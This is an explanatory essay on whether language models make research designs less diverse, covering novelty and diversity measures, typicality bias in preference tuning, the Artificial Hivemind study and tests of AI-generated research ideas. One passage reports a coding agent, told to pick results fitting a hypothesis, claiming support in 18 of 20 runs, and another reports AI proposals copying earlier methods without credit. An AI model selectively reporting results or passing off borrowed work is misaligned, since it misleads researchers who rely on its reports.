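# Originality and diversity in AI-assisted research design, and the value of unassisted human research

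## Research designs, novelty and diversity: definitions and measures

A research design is the set of choices that turns a question into a study: the hypothesis, what the researchers manipulate or compare, the controls, the measures, the sample and the analysis. Researchers have always borrowed many of these choices from their teachers and from earlier papers. Now they also borrow from large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text, which can propose a hypothesis, plan an experiment or write the code that analyses the results. If many researchers consult the same few models, and the models tend to give similar advice, the individual studies in a field could improve while becoming more alike. Testing this requires measuring how new a design is and how much a group of designs varies.

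### One question, three designs

The obvious way to study whether immigration weakens public support for the welfare state is to use an international survey in which people say whether government should provide jobs, pensions or housing. The researcher regresses their answers on the level of immigration in each country, adjusting for country and year. Most people and most models would probably suggest a survey regression like this, since it needs only public data and standard methods.

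A less common design puts an experiment inside the survey. Researchers tell a random half of the respondents what share of their country's residents are immigrants, then ask everyone about welfare. In another design, researchers find a government that assigns refugees to towns by a fixed rule, and compare attitudes in those towns before and after the refugees arrive.

These designs fail in different ways. Countries where immigration rose may have changed in other respects too, which can bias the survey regression. The information experiment avoids that problem, but it tests the effect of hearing a number, which may have little to do with the effect of new neighbours. The refugee study does measure the effect of new neighbours, but only for one kind of migrant in one country. Researchers would learn more from running all three designs than from running the survey regression three times.

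A model's default design is the one it proposes most often when given a question and little further direction. Defaults differ between models and may not match what human researchers usually do. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same immigration question, with the survey data, to Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents (language models that write and run code on their own). A regression can include immigration as a stock (the foreign-born share of the population) or as a flow (recent net arrivals). Claude Code's main analysis put both in one regression, while Codex's used one at a time. None of 342 regressions from 20 human teams used both as main variables.

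Defaults also show up when models propose new projects. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested five research-agent frameworks, which set up a language model to carry out several steps of research. Each framework used the same model and started from the same five papers about machine learning on networks. One of the papers described a method called Polynormer, and three of the five proposals had names beginning with "Poly". All five proposals mostly recombined components from the starting papers.

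### Where AI enters a project

Researchers can use AI at five stages: choosing the question, forming the hypothesis, designing the study, analysing the data and drawing the conclusion. In the example, these are choosing to ask about immigration, predicting that it lowers support, picking the survey regression over the experiment, selecting the countries and years to include, and deciding whether the estimates support the prediction. A finding about AI's effect at one stage is weak evidence about its effect at the others.

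Of the 219,655 ideas Tang and Yang generated, only 10.5% contained a research question absent from the five starting papers, whereas 90.4% contained a method absent from them. Comparison with five papers is a weak test of novelty, and language models did the labelling, but the gap is too wide for labelling error alone to explain.

*AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared hypotheses that models generated from a fixed reading list with those the same models generated after searching the literature themselves. Searching made the hypotheses more feasible, clearer and more specific, but left their originality scores roughly unchanged.

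The conclusions drawn from an analysis can also change much more than its estimates. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the number of runs in which it reported support rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20. The share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, so checking the estimates alone would have made the instruction's effect look small.

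### Novelty and diversity

Novelty is how far one idea or design differs from what already exists. Diversity is how far the ideas or designs in a set differ from one another, so it applies only to groups of papers. Novelty can increase while diversity decreases, or the reverse.

Suppose that ideas sit on a line, with existing work at zero. An idea's novelty is then its distance from zero. Four researchers each propose an idea, first alone and then with help from the same model:

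| Researcher | Idea without AI | Novelty | Idea with AI | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

With AI, every researcher's novelty rises, and the average goes from 1.5 to 3.25. But the average distance between pairs of researchers falls. Without AI, the six distances are 1, 3, 4, 2, 3 and 1, an average of 2.33. With AI, they are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.5. Three researchers now have the same idea, and nobody works on the negative side of the line any more.

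None of the four could discover this by looking only at their own work. Each proposal is further from the literature than before, but its relation to the other proposals has also changed. That relation matters for counterfactual value, which is the difference a project makes compared with what would have happened without it.

Homogenisation is a fall in diversity across people or papers, and as the table shows, it can occur even while every item improves. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) distinguish between homogenisation of language, of perspective and of reasoning. Research design belongs mostly under reasoning, but many of the available measures work on text, so they also detect homogenisation of language.

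### The story-writing experiment

The best-known demonstration of this pattern is a study of fiction writing. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote unaided, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. A separate group of 600 readers rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

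Readers rated the stories as 5.4% more novel when the writer could get one AI idea and 8.1% more novel when the writer could get five. Ratings of usefulness, which here meant roughly publishability, rose by 3.7% and 9.0% respectively. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test, while those who had scored highest gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser measured diversity by computing how similar each story was to the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. One AI idea raised similarity by 0.871 points, and five ideas raised it by 0.718. The scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.10 points, so these increases are 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. The percentages are a rough guide to the size of the effect because the range depends on the two most extreme stories.

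Doshi and Hauser liken the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the tool but the stories as a whole become less varied. The experiment supports this for a restrictive set-up, in which every request on a given topic sent GPT-4 the same prompt and writers could not steer the model or reply to it. Some of the convergence may therefore come from the prompt.

Later experiments suggest that diversity depends a lot on the set-up. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeats the task with 300 plots that a model wrote under ten different personas, and the writers who saw them produced stories as varied as those of unaided writers. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), which followed stories over many rounds, the stories from mixed groups of people and AI were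 about as diverse as those from all-human groups at first, and the most diverse of all by the end. Stories from AI-only groups were the most diverse at the start but became less so.

The 2024 result shows that novelty and diversity can diverge, but it doesn't show that they must. It also concerns short stories, which are very different from research designs.

### Cosine distance between embeddings

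The most common measure of diversity starts from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, which a model produces in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is scaled to length one, the cosine similarity of two texts is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It equals 1 when the lists are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Cosine distance is one minus that. For a set of *n* texts with embeddings *e*, the mean pairwise cosine distance is

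$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - e_i \cdot e_j\right)$$

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Three designs with the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) have pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0 and 0.6. Their distances are 0.2, 1 and 0.4, and the mean distance is 0.53. Replacing the last design with one at (0.96, 0.28), much closer to the other two, changes the distances to 0.2, 0.04 and 0.064 and lowers the mean to 0.10.

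Cosine distance between embeddings can also measure novelty. Tang and Yang average the embeddings of the five starting papers and take each new idea's distance from that average. If the average is at (1, 0), an idea at (0.8, 0.6) has a novelty of 0.2, regardless of what other ideas are proposed.

Raw scores mean little without a baseline. In the story experiment, the writers who never saw an AI idea still wrote stories that averaged 82.85 out of 100 in similarity to AI ideas picked at random from the same topic. Sharing a topic accounts for most of the score, so any effect of AI must appear in the remaining points.

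A deeper problem is that an embedding mixes everything in a text together. *StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with ideas for washing clothes using less water. Cleaning with pressurised carbon dioxide and cleaning with near-critical water use the same mechanism, a pressurised fluid, but their descriptions share few words, so an embedding can place them too far apart. Two other ideas both use microbubbles, but in one the bubbles stick to dirt and float it away, and in the other ultrasound shakes the bubbles until they scrub the fabric. An embedding can place these two ideas too close together, even though their mechanisms differ.

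The same mistake is easy to make with research designs. "Respondents received the immigration figure at random" and "respondents received the immigration figure on request" are almost the same sentence, but the first describes an experiment and the second a comparison of curious people with incurious ones.

Yang and colleagues address this by having a language model split each idea into purpose, mechanism and implementation, and by giving the central mechanism extra weight. Their scores agreed with the judgments of 12 experts 31% better than those of the best embedding method. Tang and Yang take the simpler precaution of embedding only the research question and method extracted from each paper and AI proposal. This reduces the influence of writing style, but the embeddings can still fail to capture a one-word difference in how people enter a study.

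### Jaccard similarity between lists of choices

The alternative is to ignore the prose and list the choices. Jaccard similarity is the number of choices two designs share, divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose design A is a survey regression with six listed choices: immigrant stock, ordinary least squares, country and year effects, the 2006 survey wave, a sample of 13 rich countries, and clustered standard errors. Design B replaces immigrant stock with immigrant flow and keeps the rest. A and B share five of the seven distinct choices they list between them, so their similarity is 5/7, or 0.71. Design C has five choices: immigrant stock, the 2006 wave, a multilevel model, all available countries, and a combined welfare scale. It shares two of nine choices with A, for a similarity of 0.22, and one of ten with B, for a similarity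 of 0.10. One measure of the set's diversity is one minus the average of these three similarities, which is 0.66.

Alizadeh and colleagues applied this measure to 174 yes-or-no choices in each specification, which is one complete set of analytic choices that produces one estimate. The measure ignores choices that both specifications leave out, which is sensible because any two studies omit many of the same things. Two specifications from the human teams typically had a similarity of about 0.45.

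The measure doesn't depend on wording, but it treats all choices as equally important. If only the country and year effects are removed from design A, the new version shares five of six choices with the original, a similarity of 0.83, so it counts as closer to A than design B does. Yet the country effects make the regression compare each country with itself over time. Without them, it largely compares Sweden with the United States, and the estimate can mean something entirely different. Someone also has to write the list of choices, and Alizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no coding can miss tacit judgment.

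An alternative to equal weighting is to give rare matches more weight. *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses an LLM judge (a language model that scores texts in place of a human reviewer) to compare two ideas feature by feature. Each feature gets the weight −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of human papers that match a closely related paper on that feature. A feature that matches half the time has a weight of 1, and one that matches one time in 32 has a weight of 5. This keeps common matches from dominating the score. But a common feature can matter more than a rare one. Random assignment, for example, is routine in drug trials, yet it is the design choice a reader would least want dropped.

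### Averages and human judgment

Averaging over pairs can also hide clustering. If twenty designs form two groups of ten, identical within each group and at distance 1 across groups, then 100 of the 190 pairs cross between groups and the mean distance is 0.53. Twenty different designs, each at distance 0.53 from every other, would get the same score, although the first set contains only two distinct designs. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) therefore also counts the distinct groups in a set of answers.

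Jain and colleagues also tested how well such measures track human opinion. Eleven annotators judged whether the model answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Jaccard distance between the words used had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the majority view, and embedding distance had 0.78. LLM judges that were told which kind of difference mattered for each task reached at least 0.90. Only 15 pairs came from open-ended problem-solving and design tasks, the category nearest to research design. On those pairs, the correlation fell to 0.46 for Jaccard distance and 0.66 for embedding distance, while the LLM judges scored between 0.83 and 1.00.

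The annotators also labelled pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, which can reach the same result by different methods. Jain and colleagues left those labels out because several annotators said they didn't know enough mathematics to follow the solutions. Research designs are likely to present the same difficulty, because only someone who knows the field can say whether changing a control makes a study different.

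## Why language models favour typical answers

Companies build a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, which produces a base model. In post-training, the company tunes the base model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Both phases favour typical answers, and the way software draws an answer from the finished model can strengthen this effect.

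### Predicting text and drawing an answer

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a passage. The training procedure then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the actual next token. Over billions of passages, predictions score best when the probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If half of the studies of immigration and welfare in the training text used a survey regression, a base model that fitted the text well would describe a survey regression about half the time.

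Software produces an answer by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it uses them as they are. Lower temperatures make the more likely tokens even more likely, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. With a setting called top-p at 0.9, the software keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least 90%. If four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, it keeps the first three, so no user gets the fourth.

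Prediction alone therefore gives a model a default design, but half of the researchers who consulted this base model would still get other designs. Post-training can remove much of that variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that tuned models can output the right probabilities for a set of outcomes but fail to reproduce them when asked for repeated draws.

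### The typicality-bias result

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this narrowing to the people who rate answers. In preference tuning, raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the company tunes the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may score an answer higher simply because it is typical.

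Let *x* be the prompt, *y* an answer, and π_ref(*y*|*x*) the probability that the original model gives that answer. The reward is then

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here *r*_true is how good the answer is, α is how strongly raters reward familiarity, and ε depends only on the prompt. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so a positive α penalises rare answers.

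Tuning maximises this reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the tuned model's answers. It is zero when the two models match and positive otherwise. Since the reward and the penalty are both averages over the same answers, they combine into a single expression:

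$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution proportional to the denominator. A divergence can't be negative, so the best π is that distribution itself, π_ref × exp(*r*/β), rescaled to add up to one. Substituting the reward turns the familiarity term into an extra power of π_ref, while ε cancels because it is the same for every answer:

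$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With any positive α the exponent exceeds 1, which widens the gap between common and rare answers. Suppose the original model proposes the three immigration designs with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, raters consider them equally good, and α equals β, so the exponent is 2:

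| Design | Original probability | Squared | Probability after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey regression | 50% | 0.25 | 66% |
| Information experiment | 30% | 0.09 | 24% |
| Refugee study | 20% | 0.04 | 11% |

The last column divides each square by the sum of the squares, 0.38. Squaring raises the chance that two researchers who ask separately receive the same design from 38% to 50%. With an exponent of 5 instead of 2, the survey regression would make up 92% of the answers and the refugee study less than 1%.

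A better design can overcome this if raters recognise that it is better. For the refugee study to appear as often as the regression, its true-reward term must be 2.5 times as large under the original probabilities, and 6.25 times as large after squaring. Because that term is exponential, squaring doubles the advantage in true reward that the refugee study needs.

### Do raters favour familiar text?

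*Verbalized Sampling* tests the assumption on HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in likelihood between it and the other answer was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

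This is good evidence that raters reward something correlated with typicality. It is weaker evidence that they like familiarity itself, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more typical. The estimates also can't go directly into the exponent, because they use the average log-probability per token while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, and because β depends on how a company trains its model.

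### Narrowing before preference tuning

If raters were the main cause, models should narrow mostly during preference tuning. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested two model families, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, after each stage of post-training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example instructions and answers, without ratings. After that stage alone, a model's 50 answers to an open-ended question had an average cosine similarity above 0.7 for most of the 100 questions. Preference tuning and a final round of reinforcement learning raised the similarity only modestly.

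To find out whether fine-tuning creates the favourites or reveals them, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples. Thirty of these showed the format for a metaphor, but none concerned the five topics in the test. The model still settled on a favourite comparison for four of the five. Adding one example of the existing favourite raised its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and 48% of the model's metaphors for time still involved a river. The model took up the sandwich comparison only after five to seven copies of the example were added.

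These results suggest that the favourites come from pretraining and that fine-tuning amplifies them. But in a preliminary analysis, how often a comparison appeared in the pretraining text didn't by itself predict which one would dominate, so the explanation that a model repeats the most frequent comparison is incomplete.

Experiments have demonstrated that post-training narrows a model's answers, but the stage that narrows them most depends on the model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of models that went through the same three stages with different data. One lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning and the other in preference tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference tuning reduced it. Typicality bias can amplify the narrowing, but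 it can't have started it in models whose answers narrowed before training used anyone's ratings.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

The typicality result concerns one model at a time. Homogenisation across a field would be less worrying if researchers could avoid it by using different models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 open-ended questions drawn from real chatbot conversations. Each of 25 models answered every question 50 times, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9.

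For 79% of the combinations of model and question, the 50 answers had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, used several of the same phrases to describe a line of iPhone cases. The models' metaphors about time seemed to form two groups, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

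Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgments of the answers, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models' scores correlated less well with these judgments on answers of similar quality than on the full set. If a reward model gives different scores to answers that people like equally, tuning will push the language model towards the higher-scoring one even though people don't prefer it. Some of the drop is a statistical artefact, however, because correlations generally fall when the items differ less.

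### What survived re-evaluation

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined three of the study's main results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They collected 9,000 metaphors on 12 topics from 15 newer models, and Jiang and colleagues gave them the original answers of 43 models.

Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new time metaphors and 90.2% of the old ones, while weaving appeared in only 13.6% and 3.3%, so the metaphors did not fall into two main groups. Thieves and pickpockets were more common than weaving in both sets, and many rarer comparisons also appeared, such as trains, glaciers and candles. Time was also a favourable example for finding repetition, since each model's answers varied less on that topic than on any of the other 11. Schaeffer and colleagues stress the long tail of rare comparisons, which shows that models can produce alternatives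 without retraining. Still, answers that use the same comparison 80% or 90% of the time are, if anything, more concentrated than answers split between two groups.

The similarity scores still show that models repeat ideas, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same question. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, which is about 0.11. That is a weak baseline because a shared topic raises similarity by itself. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of same-question pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

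Newer models did no better on the original measure. Their answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the 2025 result.

The earlier study also inferred from the failure of that sampling method that developers would have to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues found no good evidence that the method increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other remedies. Rewording the prompt spread the answers out in embedding space but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

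Neither team measured how varied people's answers to the same questions would be, and "time is a river" was already a cliché long before language models used it. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Models and people on creativity tests

*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) compares language models with people. The details here come from their 2025 preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same*, which compared seven models from seven developers with 102 people recruited online, using three standard tests. In the alternative uses test, participants and models listed creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. In forward flow, they started from a word and kept writing the next word that came to mind. In the divergent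 association task, they listed ten words as unrelated to each other as possible.

Originality measures how far an answer is from its prompt or, in the last test, how far apart the ten words are. Diversity is the average cosine distance between different respondents' answers.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Diversity, models | Diversity, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
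| Forward flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models scored higher than people on originality in two of the three tests, but their answers were much less diverse in all three. Some of this diversity gap reflects the format of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only the one-word answers to the alternative uses test, the gap fell from 0.28 to 0.14, which is still a large effect.

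Telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible raised their diversity on that test from 0.459 to 0.576. Telling them to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so part of the gain may come from changing the prompt, regardless of what it asks for.

These models date from 2024. Models from different companies seem to have become more alike since then, according to *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026), which examined three years of releases. The average distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the questions from the hivemind study, and it fell faster on the alternative uses test.

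### Shared data and methods

The usual explanation is that companies train their models on much the same material. heise's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group* reports that Wenger expected the result because every model learns from roughly the entire internet. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to large public collections of web pages such as Common Crawl, and adds that companies use similar architectures, the same next-token objective and overlapping tuning methods. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may also be learning from text that other models wrote, but say the causes remain unclear because companies keep training details private.

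This is plausible but still conjecture. None of these works tests it directly by training otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and comparing their answers. The closest evidence is ambiguous. Wenger and Kenett compared five models from Meta's Llama family, which presumably share more data and methods with one another than with competitors' models. The average distance between them was 0.441, against 0.445 between unrelated models. Companies' data may already overlap so much that having the same developer adds little similarity, or shared data may matter less than people assume. With only five models, the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference.

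### Papers in the prompt

When researchers ask a model for a design, the prompt usually includes earlier papers that they have pasted in or a research agent has retrieved. A language model computes the probability of each token from everything before it, so a paper in the prompt makes its terms and methods more likely to appear in the answer. If many researchers supply the same well-known papers, the model's answers may shift towards the same designs.

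The "Poly" proposals that Tang and Yang collected all started from the same five papers, so they can't show how the model would have answered without those papers. To measure the papers' effect, a study would have to keep the question fixed and swap the papers.

Wenger and Kenett's preprint includes a small version of this test. Two of its prompts for the alternative uses test differed only in whether they included three sample answers to illustrate the format. The models' diversity was 0.466 with the samples and 0.459 without them. Three short samples apparently didn't narrow the models' answers, but five detailed papers on the topic could have a much stronger effect. We can infer from how the models work that papers influence the output, but it is still conjecture that they make different researchers' designs more alike.

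### From metaphors to research designs

Most of this evidence comes from tasks involving metaphors, slogans and unusual uses for forks. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) note in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* that laboratory creativity tasks fall short of real creative achievement. Research design also differs from these tasks in ways that could make models' answers either more or less uniform.

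Most metaphors for time are about equally acceptable, so the true-reward term hardly varies and familiarity can determine which is preferred. Research designs differ in quality, so tuning could teach a model to prefer an unusual design that removes a serious bias, provided raters notice the bias. A rater who can't tell whether a control is valid will judge the unusual design and a familiar one equally good, which gives the familiar one the advantage. HelpSteer's ratings are of general chatbot answers, so they can't be used to determine which of these happens when specialists rate research designs.

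Agreement isn't always a fault, either. If 25 models all recommend random assignment for a drug trial, they are probably right.

A design also combines many choices. Suppose it has six independent two-way choices, and the original model picks the usual option 70% of the time on each. It then picks all six usual options in 12% of its designs. An exponent of 2 raises the usual option's share to 84% on each choice, and the share of designs with all six usual options to 36%. Most designs would still include at least one unusual option, so counting identical answers, as one can with river metaphors, would miss much of the convergence.

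Real research tasks also give a model data, constraints and several rounds of feedback, any of which might lead it to less typical answers. Models that reason at length before answering produce a wider range of hypotheses. Human researchers have habits too, so a fair comparison is between models and specialists working on the same research question.

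## Testing whether a single AI-generated idea is original

Researchers can test whether an idea is original by asking experts how novel it seems, by carrying it out, or by searching for earlier work that contains it. They have applied all three tests to proposals from language models, mostly in natural language processing (NLP). The models have done best in expert ratings, but their worse results on the other two tests cast doubt on those ratings.

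### Expert ratings

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared a model's research proposals with those of NLP researchers. They paid 49 researchers to write one proposal each and 79 to review proposals, and 24 did both. Every proposal described a new prompting method (a way of wording or sequencing instructions to a language model) for one of seven topics, such as factual accuracy, social bias or computer code. They generated an AI proposal on each topic a writer chose, so neither side could gain by picking more exciting topics.

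The AI proposals came from a research agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. For each topic, the agent retrieved papers, generated 4,000 short ideas and discarded near-duplicates. It then ranked the rest by having the model repeatedly pick the better of two ideas. Reviewers saw the top-ranked ideas and a third set that Si had picked by hand from the agent's output.

Writing style could have revealed the source, so all the proposals followed the same template and a language model rewrote them in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time.

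Reviewers scored the proposals for novelty on a scale from 1 to 10. The AI proposals averaged 5.64, Si's hand-picked set 5.81, and the human proposals 4.84. The AI proposals' lead over the human proposals was statistically significant whether each data point was a review, an idea or a reviewer.

Neither average is high. On a very similar form from the team's later study, a 5 means an idea differs too little from earlier work to justify a new paper, and a 6 means it probably differs enough. Neither the AI proposals' lead in overall quality (4.85 against 4.68) nor their slightly lower feasibility rating was statistically significant.

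The reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers into two halves and checked whether the second half agreed with the first about which proposals belonged in the top and bottom quarters. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same calculation gives 71.9% for reviews of finished papers on language models at ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. Random disagreement makes a single proposal's score unreliable, but it doesn't by itself create a gap between two groups. The novelty gap must therefore come from something the AI proposals had in common, which might be originality or something reviewers mistake for it.

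### Duplicates among the generated ideas

Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent generated on each topic were distinct. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of any earlier idea. The agent kept repeating itself even though its prompt included the titles of its previous ideas and an instruction to avoid them.

The count of distinct ideas depends on the similarity cut-off. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same question can score above 0.8 even when they express different ideas, so some of the discarded ideas may have been distinct. But even if the true number were five times as high, three quarters of the 4,000 would still be repeats.

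The reviewers compared each proposal with the literature but did not see the pool of proposals it came from, so they could rate an idea as novel even if the agent would give it to many other users.

### Carrying the ideas out

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method would work, and some reviewers in the 2024 study wrote that their scores assumed it would. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from that study, so the ideas could be judged by their results. They presented the work, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, at ICLR 2026.

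Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or a model had written it. Nineteen carried out human ideas and 24 AI ideas, spending an average of 103 hours each. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the core method. Each wrote a short paper on the results, and 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews.

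The table shows the average scores for these 43 ideas. Effectiveness is how well reviewers expected the method to work or, after the experiments, how well it worked.

| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
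| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost about one point on novelty and nearly two on each of the other scores. The human ideas lost 0.63 points on the overall score and hardly changed on the rest. The AI ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four scores.

The experiment shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but only suggests that the human ideas ended up better. The human ideas finished ahead on every score, but none of the differences is statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point. If each review counts separately, the human ideas lead significantly on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, though still not on novelty. The first analysis is safer, because several reviews of the same paper aren't independent evidence.

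Differences in how people carried out the ideas probably don't explain the fall. Reviewers gave the two groups nearly identical scores for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality. The researchers made about three changes per idea in both groups. In six of the AI projects, they replaced a planned evaluation by human participants with an automatic one. This weakened those projects, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

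The ideas changed less between the two reviews than the reviewers' focus did. With results to look at, almost all the reviewers considered how well the method performed, and many noticed missing comparisons or high costs that the reviewers of the proposals had overlooked. Poor results can lower even the novelty score, because the form asked whether an idea brings fresh insights as well as whether it differs from earlier work, and a method that performs no better than a simple prompt offers few insights. The fall in novelty scores therefore shows that the earlier scores depended partly on optimism about results, but it doesn't prove that the AI ideas were unoriginal.

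For someone deciding which proposal to pursue, the correlations are more worrying than the averages. An idea's novelty score before the experiments was almost uncorrelated with its score afterwards (−0.02 for AI ideas and −0.08 for human ones), so the first score didn't help predict which ideas reviewers would later consider novel. With so few ideas and so few reviews of each, though, a modest positive correlation could have gone undetected.

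### Searching for earlier work

A reviewer can mark an idea down for resembling an earlier paper only after recalling or finding that paper. Suppose an idea has one close precursor and each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of knowing it. Three reviewers would all miss it 51% of the time (0.8³). The reviewers in the 2024 study faced this problem, since only two to four people reviewed each proposal and each review took about half an hour. In 80 of their 298 reviews, they still linked to papers that they thought made the method less novel.

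In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for similarities between 50 AI-generated research documents and existing papers, rather than rate the documents for novelty. When an expert reported a match, Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier paper's authors to check it.

These checks confirmed that 24% of the documents either copied the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from earlier work. Including unconfirmed matches, the figure was 36%. In the published version, Gupta and Pruthi report that the experts found partial overlap with prior work in another 32% and judged only a small fraction completely original. None of the copied documents acknowledged their sources.

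A proposal can copy a method without copying any sentences. In the immigration example, a model might propose a "demographic salience cascade" in which a random half of respondents learn how many immigrants live in their country. This is the information experiment under a new name, but the proposal might share no distinctive phrases with the papers that introduced the method.

This is one reason automatic checkers struggle. The copied documents had passed the plagiarism checks built into the systems that generated them, and other detectors also did poorly at catching them in controlled tests. Human reviewers can also miss such matches. One of the AI proposals that Si and colleagues published as an example matched an existing paper, and its reviewers hadn't noticed.

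The 24% figure is based on 50 documents, so its 95% interval runs from about 14% to 37%. Experts told to look for copying may also see it too readily, and authors may be quick to recognise their own work in someone else's proposal. To tell whether 24% is unusually high, the same experts would have to search equally hard for precursors of human proposals. But the finding that reviewers can miss a close match doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

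A search can show that an idea isn't original by finding a precursor, but it can't prove that an idea is original, because a search that finds nothing may have been too short or used the wrong terms.

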